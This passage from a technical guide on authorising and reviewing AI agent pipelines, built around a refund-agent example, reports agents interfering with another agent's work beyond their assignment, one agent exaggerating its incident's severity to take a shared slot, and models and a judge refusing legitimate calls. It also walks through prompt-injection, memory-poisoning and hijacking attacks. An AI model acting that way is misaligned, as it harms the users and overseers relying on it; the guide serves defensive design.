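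The 1.5 is just the average number of actions that the simulated tasks required, so it is less impressive than it looks. The useful result is that this number doesn't grow when the company adds more tools. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they wrote both the broker and the weak system they compared it with. They haven't yet tested the broker with a real model or inside any of the frameworks. One attack succeeded, as they expected. A thief who steals the agent's token can use it if they can also pass as the agent's software.

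### Agents with wider permissions than their assignment

Narrow tokens matter less if agents keep to their assigned work anyway. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, November 2026) tested whether they do. In one simulation, two agents running the same model each prepare a software release on shared machines. Each agent's instructions name the release it is responsible for, but its permissions cover both, so it can cancel the other agent's work. Nobody attacks the agents or tells them to interfere with each other.

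Kanchi varied three things. The agents' reward depended either on their own results or on how they did relative to the other agent. The action against the other agent was either on a list of suggested actions or merely possible with the available tools. The description of the situation either stated what that action would gain or left it out. The table shows in how many of 52 runs an agent interfered with the other's work.

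| Reward | Action against the other agent | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed, with its gain | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative result | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative result | Listed, with its gain | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The "not listed" rows each combine two sets of 52 runs, one with the gain stated and one without. Wide permissions made the interference possible, but they were the same in every row, so they didn't cause it alone. The way the software presented the options made it likely. A refund agent would be in a similar position if its screen listed every open order and it had a target for clearing more of them than its colleagues.

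Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs. When they declined, their stated reasons were mostly harm or unfairness, and much less often ownership of the work. So they might still exceed an assignment when doing so seems harmless. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the test.

A second simulation, in which two agents each handled a security incident, tested two defences: ordinary code that refused any action on an incident that didn't belong to the caller, and a smaller model that reviewed each action. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of the runs with Claude and 14 of those with DeepSeek. Both defences stopped all the interference, and the only such missed deadline was in one run with the reviewing model.

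In that run, the agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident and so took a shared slot from the other. Neither defence could block this, because the agent had changed only its own incident. Likewise, a token limited to order 1182 can't stop an agent from misreporting why that order deserves a refund.

Kanchi argues that companies can't narrow permissions to each task, because assignments change hourly and access rules change slowly. The successful defence weakens this argument, because it relied on a list of who was responsible for what. A company that keeps such a list in its ticket system could use it to issue a token for each ticket. Narrowing permissions is still difficult where nobody records assignments or where two employees share a case. The test also used a deliberately clear division of work and situations designed to reward interference, so its rates don't predict how often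 agents will interfere in an ordinary company.

### What a valid token can't prove

Like the signed messages in aiAuthZ, Ana's token shows who gave the agent authority but not whether she wanted a particular refund. If a customer's hidden text leads the agent to refund €180 on order 1182, the call still passes every check.

Dissanayaka traces this to when OAuth records consent. The user approves once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never pictured. This was less of a problem when users clicked a button for each action, because each click showed what they wanted.

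A token limited to €40 on order 1182 would stop the €180 refund, but only if the model can't set that limit on its own. Suppose the agent's software requests a token for whatever amount the model has just written. If the model writes €180, the authorisation server checks that Ana may refund €180 and issues a matching token. That token is as narrow as possible but adds no protection. The software should take the amount from Ana or the order record before the model reads the customer's message, or from an approval of the exact call.

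MCP's method for requesting more permission has a similar weakness. When a token lacks a scope, the server can refuse the call and name the required scope. The client then asks the authorisation server for a new token, which may involve asking the user. Dissanayaka warns against approving such a request merely because the agent made it. If Ana sees only "allow refunds?", she can't tell whether the agent needs the permission for her task or because of something it read.

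### Revocation and long tasks

A company may need to withdraw authority that an agent already holds, for example after someone steals Ana's laptop. Revoking her original token doesn't automatically cancel the ones the agent obtained with it. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a single event that doesn't closely link the new token to the old one.

Suppose each exchanged token lasts five minutes and the company revokes Ana's original token at noon. If the refund agent exchanged that token just before noon, the new one works until almost 12:05. Just before it expires, the payment agent can exchange it for another that lasts until almost 12:10. With a token lifetime of T and k exchanges, authority can last for nearly k × T after the revocation.

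An authorisation server can reduce this to T by never letting a new token outlast the one it replaces. It can also record which tokens came from which and revoke them together, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does. Services then have to check each token with the server before accepting it, which adds a request but ends access almost immediately. Connections that are already open may still continue. Lotfi and colleagues list a weakness in A2A in which a stream of updates can continue after revocation.

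Short-lived tokens are inconvenient for long tasks. If the warehouse has to inspect the milk jug before the refund, the agent may need Ana's authority three days after she asked. OAuth handles this with a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. Jones and colleagues expect that authorisation servers won't issue refresh tokens in most token exchanges, but allow them when work has to continue in the user's absence. An MCP client may request a refresh token but might not get one.

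A refresh token is more valuable to a thief than an access token because it lasts longer. But at every refresh, the authorisation server can check whether Ana still works for the company and whether the agent may still act for her. It can't check whether the customer still wants the refund. If the customer has since accepted a replacement jug, the agent has to learn that from the order record.

Permissions can also build up during a long task. Under the July revision of MCP, a client that needs another scope is supposed to request it together with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access halfway through. Tabata presents this as useful for long-running agents. But an agent that needs to read orders on Monday, email a customer on Tuesday and make a refund on Wednesday ends up with a token for all three. If it reuses that token for other customers' cases, it starts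 each one with more permission than it needs. Separate tokens for each task avoid this, but they require more requests and perhaps more questions to Ana.

### Services that accept only a service account

Many older services can't read a token that names both a user and an agent, and agents often don't have their own identity to put in one. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

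With such a service, the user's authority can be passed only as far as the last program that can interpret it. If that program is a gateway that checks Ana's limit before using the service account, the agent exchanges her token for one whose audience is the gateway. The gateway's log should include each payment's reference number so that staff can match it to the old service's log, which records only the service account.

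Only the gateway should hold the password, as in aiAuthZ. An old script that still uses it could pay refunds without any check of Ana's limit, and those refunds wouldn't appear in the gateway's log.

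## Reviewing and testing a whole pipeline

A review has to cover everything that gives the agent authority, supplies it with text or carries out its calls. Someone who reviews only the agent's code won't find the old script that still holds the refund service's password.

### Listing the parts

The reviewer starts with an inventory. For the refund agent, it could look like this:

| Kind | Entries |
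|---|---|
| People | Ana, her manager, customers, the administrators who set refund limits, the authors of outside tools |
| Agents | Refund agent, payment agent |
| Text sources | Ana's requests, company instructions, customer messages, order records, tool descriptions, saved notes |
| Tools | Fetch a message, look up an order, issue a refund, email a customer, save a note |
| Credentials | Ana's login session, the refund service account, every copy of that account's password |

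Searching for every copy of the password would find the old script. SC Media's *After the identity fix* recommends asking, for each tool that changes something, whether it verifies that the user requested the action or only that the agent is allowed to call the tool. The refund tool, as first described, verifies only the agent's permission.

Tool descriptions count as text sources because the model reads them. A supplier can change a tool after the company has approved it, so Surapani and colleagues recommend recording each tool's version, its origin and a fingerprint of its schema, and reviewing the policy again when any of these changes.

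### Drawing two graphs

Surapani and colleagues keep authority and content in separate graphs. The delegation graph shows who gave authority to whom. The provenance graph shows where text came from and where it can go. For the refund agent, they could look like this:

```
Delegation graph
  Ana (up to €200) --------> refund agent --> payment agent --> refund service
  Company (up to €5,000) --> refund agent

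Provenance graph
  Customer's message --> refund agent --> amount, account --> refund service
                         refund agent --> saved note --> later sessions
  Order records -------> refund agent --> email --> customer
```

At each arrow in the delegation graph, the reviewer checks that the recipient gets no more authority than the giver had. Two arrows lead into the refund agent, so the reviewer must also find out which of the two limits the refund service applies. If the payment agent logs in with the service account, Ana's €200 limit has no effect.

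The reviewer follows every path in the provenance graph that starts with text outsiders can write and ends at a tool that changes something. Paths from private records to outside recipients need the same attention, even if the agent is allowed to use every tool along the way. The refund agent is allowed to look up orders and email customers, but by combining the two it could send one customer another customer's address. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits such combinations to what the task needs.

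### Marking the crossings

Next, the reviewer notes what each crossing does to the security context and which code could refuse a call there. This is the result for the refund agent as first described, with a memory and an outside tool added:

| Crossing | Known before | Known after | Code that can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's message enters the context window | Its author | A label the model may ignore | None |
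| The agent saves a note for later sessions | The message behind the note | The note's text | None |
| The model's call reaches the refund tool | Ana's request | An order number and an amount | The schema check, for form only |
| The tool calls the refund service | Ana's name and limit | The service account | The refund service, above €5,000 |
| A supplier updates a tool | The version the company approved | The new version | None |

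An entry of "None" isn't always a fault. The agent has to read complaints, so no code should block them. But some later code must be able to refuse a refund that a complaint caused, and that code needs the facts to decide.

### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues use a hypothetical calendar assistant to show how much it matters where a check is placed. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, but one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The model follows the instruction, trying to read the salary from the HR system and then send the email.

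The user's request gave the agent permission only to read the calendar. A check that has both graphs refuses both calls, without having to recognise the invitation as an attack. A check with less information may not be able to:

| Position of the check | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and the values | The source of the values, unless other software supplies it, and calls that a second agent makes by another route |
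| In the email tool | The recipient | The invitation, so this email looks like one the user requested |
| At the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | The task, so it must refuse all outside email or allow this one |
| In the software that runs the whole task | The request, the invitation and the call | Calls that bypass this software |

No single point in the pipeline has access to all the facts and controls every route. The refund agent needs one check in the software that runs the task and another at the refund service. The second check would also catch the old script. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, from an open-source security community, defines how agent platforms provide places to attach such checks, so that one policy can work across several frameworks.

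### Other ways to divide the system

The three boundaries used so far are one choice among several. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers, mark seven. OWASP's list of ten risks, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced, is organised by what can go wrong instead of where. The three schemes correspond roughly like this:

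| Chen and colleagues' boundary | Boundary in the three-part division | Nearest OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | None | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| Outside content and agent | Semantic | Agent goal hijack |
| Planning and execution | Operational | Unexpected code execution |
| Agent and tool | Operational or identity | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse |
| Running software and host computer | None | Unexpected code execution |
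| Memory and future sessions | Partly semantic | Memory and context poisoning |
| Supply chain and organisation | None | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |

The remaining OWASP risks are insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. They don't belong to any one boundary.

The seven boundaries are more complete, and a reviewer can mark each one on a diagram. But none of them is specifically the point where a service receives the agent's login instead of the user's, so a reviewer could examine the boundary between agent and tool thoroughly without asking whose refund limit applies. OWASP's list works better as a final check, because one risk can arise in several places.

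*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) also has three boundaries, for content, delegation and identity. Its identity boundary concerns whether the process that answers a message is really the agent assigned to that position, which can change when the software retries a failed call. This is unrelated to Ana's limit. Because similar names can refer to different questions, a reviewer should write down the question for each boundary as well as its name.

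### What three boundaries leave out

Memory is the most serious omission. If the agent saves a customer's false claim as a note, the original message may be gone by the time a later session reads the note. Chen and colleagues compared twelve defences, including CaMeL and FIDES, and found that none explicitly protected saved memory. Leong's signed records, published later in 2026, fill part of this gap by showing which program saved a note. In the provenance graph, a saved note should be both a destination and a text source, and it should keep the label of the person who supplied the original text.

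The three crossings also leave out the supply chain, because a tool's supplier takes no part in Ana's session. An update can change what the refund tool does without changing anything at the crossings. Only one of the twelve defences addressed where tools come from.

An agent can also leak private data in a call that is otherwise correct. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist. The agent sends the weather service the cancer hospital's full name and address, although the city would have been enough. Nobody has injected anything, the call serves the user's purpose, and the user has the authority to make it.

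Li and Xu gave 20 everyday tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary private data. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to between 36% and 76%. The remedy is software between the agent and the tool that reduces each value to the least detail the tool needs, such as replacing a hospital's address with "New York, NY". The models tested are old, but this remedy doesn't depend on the model.

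### Three refunds and three controls

The reviewer can now test the controls against specific calls. The table uses three refund calls for order 1182 from earlier examples and three controls:

- **Fixed plan:** the software allows only the tool calls planned from Ana's request before any model reads the customer's message.
- **Permitted values:** the order must be 1182, the account must be ACCT-2051, and the amount must be within the agent's €5,000.
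- **User's limit:** the amount must be within Ana's €200.

| Refund call | Fixed plan | Permitted values | User's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for a summary, but the customer's message leads the model to refund €150 to the account on file | **Stops it** | Allows it | Allows it |
| Ana asks for €150 to go to the new account in the message, ACCT-7730 | Allows it | **Stops it** | Allows it |
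| Ana asks for €900 to go to the account on file | Allows it | Allows it | **Stops it** |

If the company leaves out any one control, it pays one of these refunds. Real controls can overlap more than these do. For example, a CaMeL policy could refuse ACCT-7730 because the number came from a customer, and a €200 ceiling in the permitted values would stop the €900 refund.

An agent without a fixed plan needs another way to stop the refund Ana never requested. SC Media proposes that the software running the agent sign a record of the user's request and the operation it requires, and that each tool check the calls it receives against this record. If the record permits only a summary, a refund call wouldn't match. The software still has to infer the right operation from Ana's request, which is difficult if the request is vague.

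Once Ana has asked the agent to deal with the message, none of the three controls stops a customer who claims €150 for the €40 jug. To catch the false claim, the software still has to take the price from the order record.

### What to measure

A test of the whole pipeline needs at least five measurements, because each can look good while another is bad:

| Measurement | How to calculate it | What it describes |
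|---|---|---|
| Attempted forbidden calls | Forbidden cases in which the model writes the call ÷ all forbidden cases | The model |
| Executed forbidden calls | Forbidden cases in which the call takes effect ÷ all forbidden cases | The checks |
| Refused legitimate calls | Legitimate calls that a check refuses ÷ all legitimate calls | The cost of the checks |
| Completed tasks | Legitimate tasks finished correctly ÷ all legitimate tasks | The agent's usefulness |
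| Traceable actions | Actions that the log links to a named person ÷ all actions | The ability to investigate |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published tests report how many attacks a defence stops but not how much legitimate work it blocks. A defence that stops 95% of attacks but blocks 40% of legitimate actions would be impractical.

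*SudoBench* makes this omission impossible. In its 135 pairs of otherwise identical requests, a model gets credit only if it carries out the permitted one and refuses the other, so refusing everything scores zero. These are the averages for ten models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| What the agent has | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about permissions or sources | 5.8% |
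| Source labels and a list of permissions | 49% |
| The same, plus a perfect check that blocks every forbidden call | 63% |

Without the extra information, the two requests look the same to the model, so the 5.8% is due to chance. The bottom row is calculated from the models' answers. Even with no forbidden call getting through, the models failed to carry out 37% of the legitimate requests. No check can fix this, because a check can only refuse calls that a model has already written. When the models gave a reason, it was most often that the data was sensitive.

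Faulty tests can also make a defence look effective. If an attack never reaches the model, the test may still record it as blocked by the defence. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends test software that raises an error when this happens. It also examined 367 decisions by a language model judging tool calls. The judge blocked 6% of the legitimate calls and missed the only attack. One attack is too few to estimate the judge's miss rate, but the wrongly blocked calls show that it can disrupt legitimate work.

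### What zero failures can prove

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical studies in which no patient has had a particular side effect. Some values are:

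| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

The rows for 48 and 29 trials apply to ScopeGate's two sets of refused attacks. If its ten legitimate calls were independent trials, they would not rule out a false refusal rate as high as 26%. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark that used only five attempts for most of its results on leading models, warns against treating a zero result from so few attempts as a guarantee.

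Even these bounds are too optimistic for hand-picked attacks. The formula assumes the trials are a random sample of the attacks the system will face, but real attackers don't choose at random, as the adaptive attacks on model defences showed.

The trials are also not independent. If ten attacks each misspell an account number, checking the number against a list stops them all, so testing all ten shows little more than testing one. *PACE* (2026), a test of another check on tool calls, accounts for this by grouping attacks on the same task when it estimates uncertainty. ScopeGate's 29 refused calls all came from a single run, and Mellafe Zuvic limits the claim to the attacks written and the number of rounds allowed.

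If a check is simple and written in ordinary code, reading the code often gives better evidence than running more attacks. A reviewer can confirm that "0 ≤ amount ≤ 200" excludes €900 without testing every amount. The formula is more useful for estimating how often the check refuses legitimate calls, since the company can draw a random sample of those calls from its records. If the check allows all 299 refunds in a random sample of legitimate ones, the company can be 95% confident that the check would refuse no more than 1% of similar refunds.

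### An experiment on trust between agents

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (September 2026), Safin, Zisad and colleagues measured compromised decisions separately from their effects. In their pipeline, a Supervisor passes on the task, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects the action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of email records. The Supervisor follows a fixed order, while the Researcher and Validator use the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B.

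The team wrote 60 tasks, of which 36 were safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them three times under each of two attacks:

- **Memory poisoning:** a compromised routine replaced the Validator and approved every action.
- **Agent hijacking:** the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false claim that someone had already approved the action.

In the protected version, the Executor required a signed token for the specific task and checked the action against a policy. The last row of the table adds an Observer, another model call that removes false claims of approval before they reach the Validator.

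| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks in which the attack got past the Validator | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | Token and policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | Token and policy | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking | Token, policy and Observer | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

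In the memory poisoning test, the Validator remained compromised, but the Executor's checks stopped every unsafe action. The team then tested the two checks, a signed token and a policy, separately and gave the attacker the signing key. The policy alone still stopped every unsafe action, but the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign a valid one. A token can still help against an attacker without the key, but the team didn't test that.

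The hijacking rows show why a low attack rate should be reported with the share of safe tasks blocked. No unsafe action ran even without protection, but the Validator found the false approval so suspicious that it also blocked more than half of the safe tasks. The token and policy act only after the Validator has approved something, so they can't have caused the fall from 59.3% to 49.1%, which is within the variation between runs.

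The zero for unsafe actions shows that the Executor enforced the policy it received, even with a compromised Validator. It doesn't show whether the policy would recognise an unsafe action the team hadn't labelled, because the policy in the main test was a copy of the labels the team used to grade the results. The policy refused any task labelled "unsafe", and the grading counted the refusal as correct.

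Safin and colleagues addressed this with a second policy, a handwritten list of permitted actions and data that didn't use the labels. It also let no unsafe action through. This is better evidence, but the same team wrote the tasks and both policies, and the second policy agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. A company's policy may be wrong about cases nobody thought of, so someone who didn't write the policy should write some of the test cases, including calls like Ana's €900 refund.

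### What to record when a check refuses a call

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. Industry surveys like this are only a rough guide.

An audit record has to contain enough to reconstruct a decision later. For the refund to ACCT-7730, it could contain these invented entries:

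| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and call identifier | 5 December 2026, 10:42, call 7 |
| Person and session | Ana, support session 318 |
| Request | Refund €150 to the account in the message |
| Delegation chain | Ana → refund agent → payment agent |
| Authority at the time | Up to €200 on order 1182, until noon |
| Tool and version | issue_refund, version 3 |
| Values | Order 1182, €150, ACCT-7730 |
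| Source of each value | Order: the page Ana had open. Amount: Ana's request. Account: the customer's message |
| Policy version and rule | Version 12: the account must be ACCT-2051 |
| Decision | Refused |
| Approval | None requested |
| Effect | Nothing sent to the refund service |

Most of these fields are on Surapani and colleagues' list. The source of each value shows that the customer supplied the account number and the model didn't invent it. The policy version matters because the company may add ACCT-7730 to its records the next day, which would make the refusal look like a mistake.

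Nobody should be able to change the log unnoticed. One method is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks its link to the next one. This doesn't detect entries that were false when they were written. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that signed records are reliable only if the software that observes and signs them is trustworthy and its key is secret. The policy enforcement point should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it.

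A detailed log can also attract thieves because it can contain customers' messages and bank details. The company can store a reference to each message instead of its text, hide part of the account number and restrict who may read the rest. Ana still needs a readable explanation of the refusal. If she can see from it that the account number came from the message and isn't on file, she can call the customer on a known phone number and ask a manager to approve the exact refund.
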